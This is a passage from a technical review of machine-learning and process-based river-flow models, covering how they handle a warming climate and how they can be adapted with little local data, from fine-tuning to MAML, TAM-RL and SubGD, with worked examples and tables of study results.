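Much of the accuracy comes from running 16 copies of HBV with different constants and averaging their flows. Xia cites a median NSE of 0.63 for a single copy and 0.71 for 16 copies, both with constants fixed over time. Letting the constants vary daily added only about 0.02. Xia also cites an experiment in which Acuña Espinoza's group deliberately damaged the process-based part of hybrids, and the hybrids still fitted the record almost as well. The network had compensated for the wrong equations, so a good fit is weak evidence that a hybrid's physics is right.

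A hybrid also relies on space-for-time substitution. Its network learns which constants suit a warm climate by comparing warm catchments with cool ones. In a climate outside the training data, the model will still conserve water, but its constants may be wrong.

### Networks that conserve water

A developer can also build conservation into the network itself. Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, use a unit that works like a single bucket. If all the rain enters the store, its equation is

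Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Pₜ − aSₜ − bSₜ

S is the stored water and P is the day's rain. The gates a and b are the fractions of the store that leave as flow and as evaporation. Neither can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 1. With 100 mm in the store, 20 mm of rain, a = 0.05 and b = 0.03, the unit releases 5 mm as flow and 3 mm as evaporation, and 112 mm remain.

A mass-conserving LSTM tracks water in a similar way, but with many cells. It divides the day's rain among them in fractions that add up to 1, moves water between cells without creating or destroying any, and releases part of each cell's contents. Some of the released water counts as river flow and the rest as evaporation or other losses. Xia reports a median NSE for this design within 0.02 of a plain LSTM's.

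*Physics-aware Machine Learning Revolutionizes Scientific Paradigm for Machine Learning and Process-based Hydrology* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) also describes a looser approach, which adds a penalty to the training score whenever a model breaks a physical law. The penalty discourages violations in the training data but, unlike a law built into the equations, cannot rule them out in new weather. Xu and colleagues caution that rigid built-in physics can restrict what a network can learn. Farmani's group saw something like this in 15 US catchments, where adding deep drainage to their unit improved predictions in dry and snowy basins but worsened them in rain-fed ones.

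### Why a closed water budget can still be wrong

Conservation fixes the total amount of water but not how the model divides it. If the gates in the example above swap values, the unit releases 3 mm as flow and 5 mm as evaporation, and the water budget still balances. Flow measurements would expose this error in the present climate, but no measurements of a future climate exist to correct it.

Errors in the precipitation data cause a related problem. Suppose a catchment receives 1,100 mm of precipitation, of which 400 mm becomes flow and 700 mm evaporates, but the gauges record only 1,000 mm. A model that conserves water and matches the flow must put evaporation at 600 mm. Its projections of the effects of warming then start from an evaporation figure that is 100 mm too low.

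Water can also leave a catchment underground. At Castle Creek in the Black Hills of South Dakota, some water drains into an aquifer and never passes the gauge. Xia's process-based model did not predict this loss, so the surplus had to leave as river flow, and the predicted volume was 2.7 times the observed volume. An LSTM also overestimated the flow, predicting 1.5 times the observed volume.

Capping evaporation at evaporative demand rules out the most extreme drying, but the cap is only as accurate as the formula used to calculate demand. The choice of formula made a large difference in the Great Lakes study.

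### Inputs that stay within their trained range

Atmospheric scientists have tried changing a model's inputs so that their values in a warmer climate stay closer to those in the training data, as Beucler and colleagues proposed in 2024. One of their examples was humidity. Air with 20 grams of water vapour per kilogram at 80% relative humidity would contain about 26 grams after 4 °C of warming if relative humidity stayed the same. A model given relative humidity would still receive an ordinary value, even though the absolute amount may exceed anything in its training data. Relative humidity also measures how close the air is to saturation, which matters for how clouds and rain form.

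*Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (Germain, Balogh and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a global atmosphere model. A neural network replaced most of the conventional calculation of deep convection, the rising of moist air that produces thunderstorms. The researchers trained it on a simulation of the present climate, then raised sea-surface temperatures by 4 °C. With absolute humidity as input, the error in average rainfall, measured against the conventional scheme, rose from 0.65 to 0.98 mm a day. With relative humidity, the error in the warmer climate was 0.85 mm a day, so changing the input removed about 40% of the added error.

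Errors in outgoing heat radiation fell by a quarter, but errors in reflected sunlight grew, possibly because the model produced too much liquid cloud water. Other inputs, such as temperature, still fell outside the range used in training. The reference was another simulation, so the test measures how well the network imitates the conventional scheme in a warmer world, not how accurately either predicts real rain.

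Germain's group also trained a network on the warmer simulation, and it worked well in both climates. Earlier research had found that the middle latitudes of a warmer world contain useful information about today's tropics. But the tropics of a warmer world have no present counterpart, so data from today's climate does not help with them in the same way. Simulations can supply the missing training data, but the network will also learn their errors.

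River models have no equally good replacement for their inputs. Dividing each year's rainfall by the catchment's recent average would keep the input near 1 as the climate dried, but a catchment that had lost a fifth of its rain would then have about the same input as before, although its flow would have fallen. The aridity index is more promising because it keeps the balance between water and evaporative demand, but it too can move outside the range of the training data. A good replacement has to keep the information that determines flow while removing the part that drifts with the climate, and hydrologists may not find one that does both.

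### A process-based model that matches deep learning on three continents

Hydrologists have usually had to give up some accuracy to use models with built-in physics. In November 2026, Xia presented a process-based model, CaRT⁺, that largely closes this accuracy gap. It has 14 internal variables and 35 constants per catchment. A neural network derives the constants from the catchment's properties but is not part of the daily calculation. Xia began with a simpler model and used AI agents to help find its errors and test refinements, each based on a known process such as plants drawing on groundwater.

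The models trained on 1989–2008 and faced their final test on 2011–2019. The table gives the median NSE of CaRT⁺ and of a single LSTM with the same inputs:

| Test | CaRT⁺ | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 602 training rivers | 0.863 | 0.869 |
| United States, 593 training rivers | 0.765 | 0.751 |
| Australia, 505 training rivers | 0.778 | 0.762 |
| Britain, 64 rivers left out | 0.755 | 0.723 |
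| United States, 68 rivers left out | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Australia, 56 rivers left out | 0.614 | 0.692 |
| Australia, training rivers in dry years | 0.452 | 0.520 |

The claim holds for single models on rivers in the training data. The Australian result is the most persuasive of the three because Xia fixed the equations before using any Australian data. But the constants came from training on Australian rivers, so the result is evidence that the equations suit a dry continent and doesn't show that a model trained elsewhere would work on one.

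Averaging several copies of each model changes the ranking. When Xia averaged three LSTMs trained from different random starting weights, the result outperformed an average of three CaRT⁺ copies by 0.010 to 0.012 on each continent. The CaRT⁺ copies resemble one another more, so averaging them helps less. The comparison of averages is more relevant because an agency can easily run three networks, but a difference of 0.01 is too small to decide the choice.

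The gaps are larger on rivers left out of training. Xia's river-by-river comparison found statistically significant differences from this LSTM in Australia, but not in Britain or the United States. The main problem is deriving constants from properties that do not determine them well. Xia ran CaRT⁺ 32 times with random changes to the recorded properties and averaged the flows. With fairly large changes, the Australian score on rivers left out of training rose from 0.614 to 0.708. The same averaging lowered the score on the training rivers from 0.778 to 0.760, so it suits ungauged rivers better than gauged ones.

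The dry years are this study's closest test of a changed climate. In Australian years with unusually little rain, HBV overestimated flow in the median catchment by 150%, δHBV by 51%, CaRT⁺ by 17% and the LSTM by 7%. But the training years included most of the Millennium Drought, so all the models had been trained on dry conditions.

None of these scores measures the response to several degrees of warming. Xia also accepts that the relationships in CaRT⁺ are averages over training-period conditions, and that a lasting change in climate or land use would alter them. Xia suggests this may be one reason catchments respond differently after long droughts.

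### Which model to start from

An agency can have both broad data and built-in physics, because the most accurate process-based and hybrid models also learn their constants from hundreds of catchments. Whichever type of model it chooses, the agency should look for broad training data that includes rivers warmer and drier than its own. It should check that those rivers resemble its own in sunshine, geology and seasonal rainfall as well as in temperature.

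For forecasts over the next few years, a broadly trained LSTM is the safer default. It is at least as accurate as the alternatives on most rivers, handles missing snowfall and rain better, and does better on dry rivers without a gauge. The hybrid's scores were steadier in warm Alpine years, but it was not more accurate overall. An exception is a steep catchment where plausible floods exceed the highest flow the LSTM can predict.

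For projections of a climate several degrees warmer, the case for built-in physics is stronger. Training on data from many places did not stop an LSTM from overestimating water loss under warming. Requiring a model to conserve water and capping evaporation at atmospheric demand largely prevented this error. The agency would still need to run such a model with more than one formula for that demand. CaRT⁺ is a good candidate for gauged rivers, but it should first pass the warming tests that the LSTMs failed.

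## Methods for adapting a model with little local data

Once an agency has a starting model, it can use a few weeks or years of local flow observations to correct the model's output, update its internal state, or change its weights, or it can supply them to the model as an extra input. Changing the weights can correct the most kinds of error but can also do the most damage, so an elaborate method is worth using only if it performs better than the simple ones.

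### Corrections that leave the weights unchanged

The simplest option is to keep the starting model unchanged. This is the right choice when a few unusual years have made a sound model look poor. The unchanged model's score is also the baseline that every other method should beat.

A bias correction multiplies all predictions by one number:

c = total observed flow / total simulated flow

Both totals cover the support set, the few local observations available for adaptation. If the model simulated 300 mm and the river yielded 240 mm, c is 0.8. The correction removes the average error but can't fix flood timing or an error that is positive in winter and negative in summer.

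Even this one number is hard to estimate from a short record, because a model that is too high today is usually too high tomorrow as well. If the correlation between one day's error and the next day's is ρ, then n days tell us about as much about the average error as

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent days. With ρ at 0.9, 60 days are worth about 3 independent ones and a year is worth 19. If daily errors are typically 30%, the correction has a standard error of about 17% after 60 days and 7% after a year. A shortfall of 20% over two months could therefore easily be chance, and a careful forecaster would apply only part of the correction.

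Forecasters can also use recent flow measurements to correct a forecast directly. Suppose the model estimates today's flow at 10 cubic metres per second and the gauge shows 8. With the same correlation of 0.9, the forecaster should lower the forecast by 1.8 for tomorrow, by about 1 for a week ahead, and by less than 0.1 for a month ahead. A network that takes recent flow as an input can learn this kind of correction by itself. Data assimilation, a related technique, adjusts the model's internal state until the simulated flow agrees with the gauge.

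These methods work whether the weather, the catchment or the gauge has changed, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which. But they need live gauge readings, and their benefit fades within days or weeks, so they can't help project flow in 2060. In *Fine Flood Forecasts*, Ryd and Nearing (2025) note that live data are harder to obtain and use than historical records. Ryd and Nearing compare methods that change the model's weights with an earlier study, in which assimilation raised the median NSE by 8% on 539 American rivers.

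### Fine-tuning and the risk of overfitting

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on local data. Each step changes the weights by

θ ← θ − ηg

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the error on the support set rises as each weight increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.48.

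Ryd and Nearing's LSTM has about 260,000 weights, and two months of daily data provide 60 flow values. Many combinations of weights would fit those values almost perfectly, but most of them would predict other months badly. Suppose the two months contain one large storm, and the gauges recorded only half of its rain. Fine-tuning can reduce the error by doubling the model's response to all rain, but the model would then overpredict the next flood. This is an example of overfitting, in which a model treats chance features of the support set as properties of the catchment.

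A short record also covers few kinds of weather. Data from July and August, for example, contain no snowmelt, but the weights that determine summer flow also affect spring flow. Fitting them to summer data can damage what the network learned about snow from thousands of other places.

The usual remedies all limit how far the weights can move. The effect of taking few steps at a small learning rate is easiest to see when the error is a simple quadratic curve. After k steps, the weights have covered this fraction of the distance to the best fit:

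1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

λ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from the best fit in a given direction. If ηλ is 0.1, five steps cover 41% of the distance. If it is 0.001, they cover 0.5%. Stopping early therefore changes the model mainly in directions that strongly affect its error on the support set, and leaves the others almost as they were.

Another remedy is to freeze some layers, so that their weights keep their original values. Ryd and Nearing tried fine-tuning either nearly all the weights or only the last layer. That layer turns 256 hidden values into a flow and has 257 adjustable numbers. Multiplying all 257 by 0.8 multiplies every predicted flow by 0.8, just as a bias correction would. It also lowers the highest flow that the network can predict, so a ceiling of 73 mm a day, like that of the Swiss LSTM, would fall to 58. An agency that adapts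 a model during a drought should check that it can still predict a large flood.

Freezing some of a model's weights during fine-tuning does not reliably help. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) cites a study that transferred an LSTM from American rivers to Chinese ones and found that freezing had no systematic advantage over fine-tuning all the weights.

Adapting a model also requires choosing the learning rate, the number of steps and the layers to freeze. Ryd and Nearing tried 50 combinations for each river and kept the one that did best on a separate part of that river's record. An agency with 60 days of data has too little to set some aside for this test, so it has to choose the settings using data from other rivers, and they may not suit its own.

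Fine-tuning is much safer when new data are plentiful, as they often are when only the source of the weather data has changed. Taccari and colleagues trained their global river model on a reconstruction of past weather, then fine-tuned it on ECMWF's operational forecasts, which supply its inputs in daily use. The archived forecasts cover all the training rivers, so the adaptation did not depend on one short record.

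### Meta-learning

Meta-learning optimises a model's initial weights so that it predicts well after a few steps of adaptation, whereas ordinary training optimises the weights for prediction without adaptation. It trains on many tasks, usually one per river, and splits each river's data into a support set for adapting the model and a separate query set for scoring it.

The training has two loops. The inner loop copies the starting weights θ and fine-tunes the copy on one river's support set, which gives adapted weights φ. The outer loop then changes θ so that the adapted weights make smaller errors. With one inner step, the inner loop for river i is

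φᵢ = θ − α × (gradient of the support error at θ)

The best-known method of this type is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. Its outer loop calculates how a small change in θ would alter φ, and through φ the query error. That requires tracing the effect through every inner step, which takes a lot of memory and computing time. First-order MAML skips this calculation and applies the query gradient at φ directly to θ:

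θ ← θ − β × average over rivers of (gradient of the query error at φᵢ)

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed an even simpler rule called Reptile. It fine-tunes on each river for several steps and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the results:

θ ← θ + ε × average over rivers of (φᵢ − θ)

An example with one weight shows what these rules achieve. River A has its best value at 0 and a curvature of 1, so it adapts slowly. River B has its best value at 10 and a curvature of 5, so it adapts quickly. The inner learning rate is 0.1, and the support and query sets follow the same error curve. Each method then settles on a different starting weight:

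| Method | Starting weight | Total error after one step of adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 8.3 | 29.9 |
| First-order MAML | 7.4 | 26.3 |
| Reptile with five inner steps | 7.0 | 25.5 |
| Full MAML | 6.1 | 24.6 |

Ordinary training puts the starting point close to B, because B's error rises more steeply than A's. The other methods put it nearer to A, because a single step can cover a long distance toward B but not toward A. With only one inner step, Reptile would give the same result as ordinary training.

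The table also shows that the shortcut keeps first-order MAML from reaching the best starting weight. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes this bias as irreducible and Reptile's bias as unclear in general.

Meta-learning prepares a model only for the kind of adaptation it was trained on. If the support and query sets come from the same few years, the model learns to adapt to a new river in an unchanged climate. To train it for warming, a developer could take each support set from a river's cool years and the query set from the same river's warm years. This would work with either version of MAML but not with standard Reptile, whose update doesn't use a query set.

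### Inferring a summary of the site

Task-aware modulation, or TAM-RL, replaces most of this step-by-step fitting with a single calculation. Renganathan, Ghosh and colleagues designed it for rivers and for carbon uptake by plants (*Task Aware Modulation using Representation Learning*, 2023). It assumes that all sites follow the same general rules but differ in properties that nobody has recorded.

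The method uses two networks. An encoder processes the new site's few observations of weather and flow together, and condenses them into a short list of numbers, z. A small further network converts z into scales γ and shifts β. The second main network, an ordinary LSTM, predicts flow from the weather, but the scales and shifts adjust both its inputs and its hidden values h:

adjusted h = γ × h + β

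If the hidden values are 0.5 and −0.2, multiplying them by scales of 0.8 and 1.5 and adding shifts of 0 and 0.1 gives adjusted values of 0.4 and −0.2. There are far fewer scales and shifts than weights in the LSTM, so overfitting is less likely.

Training has two stages. In the first, the LSTM trains on data from all sites together, without information about which site the data come from. In the second, the encoder and the LSTM train together. The encoder receives a support window from one site, the LSTM predicts a different window from that site, and the prediction error is used to update the weights of both networks. Because the method has no inner loop, training was 3 to 14 times faster than with the other meta-learning methods the team timed.

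At a new site, passing the local observations through the encoder once adapts the model. The user can then fine-tune the LSTM on the same observations while keeping the encoder fixed. In the team's tests, fine-tuning mattered more as the local record grew.

TAM-RL has practical limits for a river with a new gauge. The river version uses 365-day windows, and the method can't handle missing weather or flow values, which are common in real records. The encoder has learned to summarise only the kinds of site in its training data. If a catchment starts to respond in a way that none of those sites did, the summary may not capture the new behaviour, and only fine-tuning can correct the result.

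### SubGD: restricting the direction of each step

*Few-Shot Learning by Dimensionality Reduction in Gradient Space* (Gauch, Beck and colleagues, 2022) proposes subspace gradient descent (SubGD), partly for adapting environmental models to a changing climate. SubGD limits the directions in which the weights may move during adaptation. It can therefore be combined with MAML or Reptile, which set the starting weights, or used with an ordinary starting model.

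Fine-tuning a network on many related tasks tends to change its weights in a few recurring combinations. A gradient from 60 days of data is a mixture of such a useful combination and noise. SubGD keeps the part that resembles changes which helped on earlier tasks and suppresses the rest. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a starting model with weights θ₀.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy on each training task, using plenty of data, and record the total weight change Δ = θ − θ₀.
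3. Average the products ΔΔᵀ over all tasks to get the auto-correlation matrix C. Each entry of C is the average product of the changes in two weights.
4. Find the directions in which the weights changed most, which are the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues, and discard the others.
5. On a new task, calculate the gradient g from the support set and step along Cg instead of g.

The developer uses the training tasks or separate validation tasks to choose the learning rate and the number of steps, so the few observations from the new river are needed only to adapt the model to it.

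### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, and fine-tuning on three rivers changed them by (2, 1), (4, 2) and (−2, −1). The products for the three rivers are

[[4, 2], [2, 1]], [[16, 8], [8, 4]] and [[4, 2], [2, 1]]

and their average is

C = [[8, 4], [4, 2]]

All three changes lie along the direction (2, 1), where C has an eigenvalue of 10. In the perpendicular direction, (1, −2), the eigenvalue is 0. On a fourth river, a short and noisy record gives the gradient (1, −1). SubGD replaces it with

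Cg = (8 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1)) = (4, 2)

which lies along the shared direction. The update subtracts a small multiple of (4, 2) from the weights. The next table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning and with a simpler method that uses only the diagonal of C, which amounts to a separate learning rate for each weight:

| Gradient | Ordinary fine-tuning | Diagonal of C only | SubGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
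| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (16, 2) | (20, 10) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (8, −2) | (4, 2) |
| (1, −2) | (1, −2) | (8, −4) | (0, 0) |

The diagonal method lets the first weight change faster but does not encode that the two weights should rise and fall together, so in the second row it still moves them in opposite directions. Gauch's group tested a diagonal version on sine waves and found it no better than ordinary fine-tuning. SubGD cannot learn a change that lies outside the shared directions, however clear the evidence for it, as the last row of the table shows.

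### Why the step is Cg

The formula follows from asking for the best small step whose shape matches the steps that training usually takes. Let C be the average of ggᵀ over random samples of data, let n be the number of weights, and assume for now that C has an inverse. The average of gᵀC⁻¹g is then exactly n, because

E[gᵀC⁻¹g] = trace(C⁻¹ E[ggᵀ]) = trace(C⁻¹C) = n

Gradients satisfy this equation only on average. SubGD requires every step Δθ to satisfy it exactly, and looks for the step that reduces the support error L the most:

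minimise L(θ + Δθ), subject to Δθᵀ C⁻¹ Δθ = n

For a small step, L(θ + Δθ) is approximately L(θ) + gᵀΔθ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier μ and setting the derivative to zero gives

g + 2μC⁻¹Δθ = 0, so Δθ = −Cg / (2μ)

Putting this back into the constraint fixes μ:

Δθ = −√(n / gᵀCg) × Cg

The square root is a single number, so it changes the length of the step but not its direction. SubGD absorbs it into the learning rate, so the update becomes θ ← θ − ηCg.

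In practice, Gauch's group estimates C from the total weight changes rather than individual gradients. On sine waves, this estimate had less than half the error of one based on shorter stretches of training, probably because totals average out the noise. The method also assumes that C stays roughly constant near the starting weights and carries over from the training tasks to the new one.

C has n² entries, or nearly 68 billion for a network with 260,000 weights, so storing only the leading directions saves a great deal of memory. If these directions are v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the step is

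Cg ≈ σ₁(v₁·g)v₁ + σ₂(v₂·g)v₂ + …

Unlike principal component analysis, the method does not subtract the average weight change before forming C. If every river had changed the weights by (2, 1), subtracting the average would leave only zeros, and C would lose the direction that all the rivers share.

To check whether shared directions exist, a developer can calculate the effective rank of C:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ

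Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.9, because one direction dominates. If the effective rank levels off as more tasks are added, the new tasks use the same directions as earlier ones. The effective rank levelled off for sine waves but not for a standard image-recognition test in which every task has new classes of object. On that test, SubGD was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning.

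### The generalization bound

A model can fit its support set closely and still predict new data badly. Gauch and colleagues prove a limit on this gap. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ support error + ζ × √[(r × (d + log l) + log(1/δ)) / m]

Here r is the number of directions kept, d is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, and m is the number of samples. The constant l limits how steeply the loss can change with the prediction, and ζ is a constant that the theorem does not specify. An agency therefore can't use the bound to predict how large its error will be, but the bound does show what the gap depends on. If d stays the same and the δ term is small, cutting r from 2,000 to 20 shrinks the square root about tenfold, as much as having 100 times more data would. With too few directions, though, the model may no longer be able to fit even the support set.

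The proof covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Gauch's group believes it extends to recurrent networks such as LSTMs but leaves this for future work. The proof also requires independent samples, and river data from successive days are far from independent. For rivers, the bound is therefore better read as an argument for using few directions than as a guarantee.

### What climate change does to SubGD's assumptions

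The true error in the bound is the average error over the distribution that produced the support set. An agency takes its support set from the recent past but will use the model in coming years. If those years are hotter or drier, the bound does not apply to them. For a loss between 0 and 1, the future error can exceed the bound by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, a measure of how little they overlap. If 30% of future days are of a kind that never occurs in the support period, and the rest are distributed as before, that distance is 0.3, however much data the agency collects from that period.

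SubGD also assumes that new tasks differ from one another in the same few ways as the training tasks did. This is plausible for a new river, since rivers differ in familiar properties such as soil depth and snow cover, but less certain for a river that has changed. If a catchment dries out and begins to behave like one that has always been dry, the directions of weight change learned from other rivers may be enough to adapt the model, as a form of space-for-time substitution.

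Other changes, such as the effect of more carbon dioxide on plants, may have no counterpart among the training rivers. The same is true of the loss of contact between groundwater and streams, the leading explanation for the changes in Victoria, if no training river has gone through it. In the two-weight example, such a change could produce the gradient (1, −2). SubGD would remove this gradient along with the noise, so the model would not adapt to the change.

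An agency can check whether a river's change lies outside the shared directions by comparing SubGD with ordinary fine-tuning on the support set. If only fine-tuning reduces the error, the change may lie outside those directions, or fine-tuning may just be fitting noise. The agency would need later observations to decide. A developer could reduce the risk beforehand by including rivers that have already changed when computing C. For example, the developer could fine-tune one copy of the model on data from a Victorian river before the Millennium Drought and another on data from the same river afterwards, then add the difference between the two copies to C.

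### Pre-training without flow records

Most of the world's rivers have weather data but no flow data. Self-supervised learning can train a network on the weather data without measured flow, by making it predict one part of its input from another. In *Streamflow prediction in data-scarce regions with semi-supervised deep learning*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network this way on 28 years of weather data from 1,265 German basins.

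In their method, an encoder condenses each day's weather and the basin's properties into a list of numbers, and an LSTM summarises the days so far. The network uses this summary to pick out the encoding of a real future day from among 128 decoys, which requires it to learn how weather develops over time. The team then added an output layer and fine-tuned all the weights on limited flow measurements. For models trained on many basins at once, the method outperformed ordinary training only when flow data were very scarce.

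Through this kind of pre-training, the network learns about p(x), how often different weather occurs, but not about p(y | x), the flow that the weather produces. Including simulated weather from a warmer climate would make future inputs less unfamiliar, but the network could not learn from it that a catchment has begun to yield less water from the same rain.

*Basin2Vec* (Talha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to replace the usual list of catchment properties. Its network turns maps of weather, terrain and land cover into a compact description of each basin for each year, without any flow data. Training makes a basin's descriptions from different years more alike, though less so when the years are far apart. The finished system then averages them into one fixed description. This helps to distinguish basins but hides changes within a basin. An agency interested in change could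 average only the recent years, although training would still have somewhat reduced the differences between years.

Self-supervised learning can also help clean the few observations available. *HydroGEM* (2025) trained a network to fill in hidden parts of American river records, then used it to flag suspicious values and suggest corrections for an expert to review. One faulty week matters far more in a record of two months than in one of 30 years. But a model trained on past records might flag a real change in the river as an error, so it is worth having an expert check its suggestions.

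### Models that adapt from examples in their input

Some recent forecasting models can adapt to a new time series without any change to their weights. Their developers train them once on a huge and varied collection of time series. The user then supplies the new series' history, and the model infers the pattern from it while forecasting. This is called in-context learning, which *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines as adaptation through supplied context while the parameters remain fixed.

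Chronos-2, an Amazon model with 120 million weights, can take up to 8,192 past time steps, or about 22 years of daily data. It alternates between combining information from different times within a series and combining information from different series at the same time (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026, *Chronos-2*). If the user supplies rainfall, temperature and flow as a group, the model can infer from the history how the river responds to rain. It learned to do this from millions of artificial groups of series with known links between them, some immediate and some delayed. Although its training data did not include river flow, the model predicted flow in German rivers far better with weather inputs than without them.

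Earlier versions of Chronos treated each series in isolation, so they could not use weather data. This may be one reason a purpose-built LSTM beat one of them in *Leveraging Exogenous Signals for Hydrology Time Series Forecasting* (2025).

TiRex-2 has a recurrent design, like an LSTM. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (*TiRex-2*, 2026) show that it can take in each new batch of observations by updating its internal state. The computation needed for each update does not grow with the length of the history, whereas Chronos-2 has to process the whole history again. For a flood service that receives new readings every few minutes, continuous updating therefore takes less computation with TiRex-2.

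In-context models avoid the overfitting that comes from adjusting thousands of parameters, but the user still has to choose which years of data to give them. Suppose a catchment produced 300 mm of flow from a typical year's rain for 18 years and has produced 240 mm for the last two. A model that weighted all 20 years equally would predict 294 mm. Given only the last two years, it would predict 240 mm, but the prediction would then depend on anything unusual about those years. A trained network need not weight the years equally, and nobody has established how much weight these models give to data from before and after such a change.

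An additional series can help separate the two. In a test on shop sales, Chronos-2 recognised a long closure when its input included a record of whether the shop was open. Without that record, its forecasts became very uncertain. A series of groundwater levels might help in the same way for a river.

These models also use less information than a hydrological LSTM. Chronos-2 does not use fixed properties such as soil or elevation, so it can't predict a river's flow without a record of past flow. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) warns that iAmTime, which learns from worked examples in its input, remains sensitive to distribution shift and to the relevance of the examples. A forecaster who expects a drought should therefore include earlier dry years in the history, even if they are old, and check that the catchment still responds as it did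 then.

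## What the adaptation experiments show

Most published experiments adapt a model to a new place, and only a few to a new climate. To judge what an experiment implies for a warming river, an agency should check whether the flows were measured or simulated, and whether the test data differ from the training data in time or only in place. It should also check whether the researchers scored the starting model before adapting it, and whether they scored floods and droughts separately from ordinary days.

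### SubGD on simulated rivers

Gauch and colleagues present one of their tests of SubGD as adaptation to climate change. They pre-trained a small LSTM, with 20 cells, on 400 basins. They then adapted it to each of 225 other basins, using between 14 and 365 daily flow values from one year, and scored it on the years that followed. The table gives the mean NSE:

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | 14 values | 30 values | 60 values | 180 values | 365 values |
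| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Plain | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.846 |
| Ordinary | SubGD | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.890 |
| First-order MAML | Plain | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.952 |
| First-order MAML | SubGD | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Reptile | Plain | 0.948 | 0.950 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Reptile | SubGD | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.958 |

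The choice of pre-training matters much more than the choice of fine-tuning. With 14 values, an ordinary starting model and plain fine-tuning leave 18.5% of the variation in flow unexplained (1 − NSE). Switching the fine-tuning to SubGD cuts that to 13.1%, switching the pre-training to Reptile cuts it to 5.2%, and doing both cuts it to 4.7%. Even with a full year of data, the ordinary starting model is less accurate than the Reptile model is with 14 values.

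Differences in training data may explain part of this gap. The setup description lists 400 basins for the initial training, but the results discussion refers to ordinary pre-training "on data from the location itself". If the ordinary model was trained on fewer basins than the others, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of meta-learning.

After meta-learning, using a year of data instead of 14 values raises Reptile's score only from 0.948 to 0.954. This doesn't show that two weeks of gauge readings are enough, because the team drew the 14 values at random from a whole year, so they cover several seasons. A model's errors persist from day to day, so 14 consecutive days would provide much less information about its average error.

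### Why the test says little about climate change

The team simulated the flows in this experiment by running HBV-EDU, a teaching version of HBV with 11 constants, on real weather and adding random noise. In the simulation, gauges don't miss snowfall, no water escapes through aquifers, and every basin follows the same equations. The basins' responses differ only in the values of a few constants, which is the kind of difference that SubGD assumes. The best median NSE, 0.977, is well above the 0.7 to 0.75 that LSTMs typically reach on measured American rivers.

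The climate does not change between training and testing either. The training data run from October 1989 to September 1999 and the test data from October 1990 to September 1999, so every test year falls within the training years. Gauch's group used space-for-time substitution, treating an unfamiliar river as a substitute for a familiar one in a future climate. But the design does not ensure that the test rivers are warmer or drier than the training rivers.

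The published table omits scores for the models before adaptation, so it can't show how much of the accuracy came from the local data. The local data probably contributed a lot, because the LSTM received four weather variables and no catchment properties. Until it adapts, such a model predicts the same flow for any two rivers with the same weather. An agency's starting model would normally receive data on each river's elevation, soil and forest cover, so local data would add less. The scores also combine all days, so they don't show accuracy separately for floods or low flows.

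The team's other tests suggest that SubGD helps most when data are very scarce. On sine waves with five samples, the mean error was 0.065 with SubGD and 0.301 with plain fine-tuning from the same starting weights, but with 20 samples the two methods did equally well. In the circuit and river tests, SubGD also helped more when the starting model was poorly prepared. On simulated electrical circuits with 10 samples, it cut the median squared error from 0.213 to 0.114 after ordinary pre-training, but only from 0.058 to 0.054 when it started from Reptile's weights.

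### TAM-RL on measured carbon uptake and river flow

Renganathan and colleagues used real measurements and also scored an unadapted model. Their first data set comes from towers that measure how much carbon plants take up. They held out 15 towers, adapted the model to each with 1 to 24 months of data, and tested it on a separate year. Their second data set covers 255 British rivers, which they split into five groups, leaving each group out of the training data in turn. They used data from 1989–1999 for adaptation and from 1999–2009 for testing.

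The table gives the root mean square error, for which lower is better:

| Method | Carbon, 1 month | Carbon, 3 months | Carbon, 12 months | Carbon, 24 months | Flow, 1 year | Flow, 2 years | Flow, 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM with site properties, unadapted | 2.232 | 2.232 | 2.232 | 2.232 | 1.364 | 1.364 | 1.364 |
| Same LSTM, fine-tuned | 2.324 | 2.267 | 1.756 | 1.621 | 1.247 | 1.201 | 1.189 |
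| TAM-RL, no site properties | 2.316 | 2.228 | 1.785 | 1.753 | 1.245 | 1.229 | 1.162 |
| MAML, no site properties | 2.709 | 2.543 | 2.129 | 2.116 | 1.401 | 1.386 | 1.384 |

With one month of carbon data, leaving the model unadapted worked best. Fine-tuning raised its error by 4%, and TAM-RL did no better. With three months, TAM-RL and the unadapted model performed equally well. Fine-tuning cut the error by 21% with a year of data and by 27% with two years. A year covers every season once, which may be why the benefit appears somewhere between three and twelve months. Exactly where it appears is uncertain, because the experiments used only 15 towers and one test year for each.

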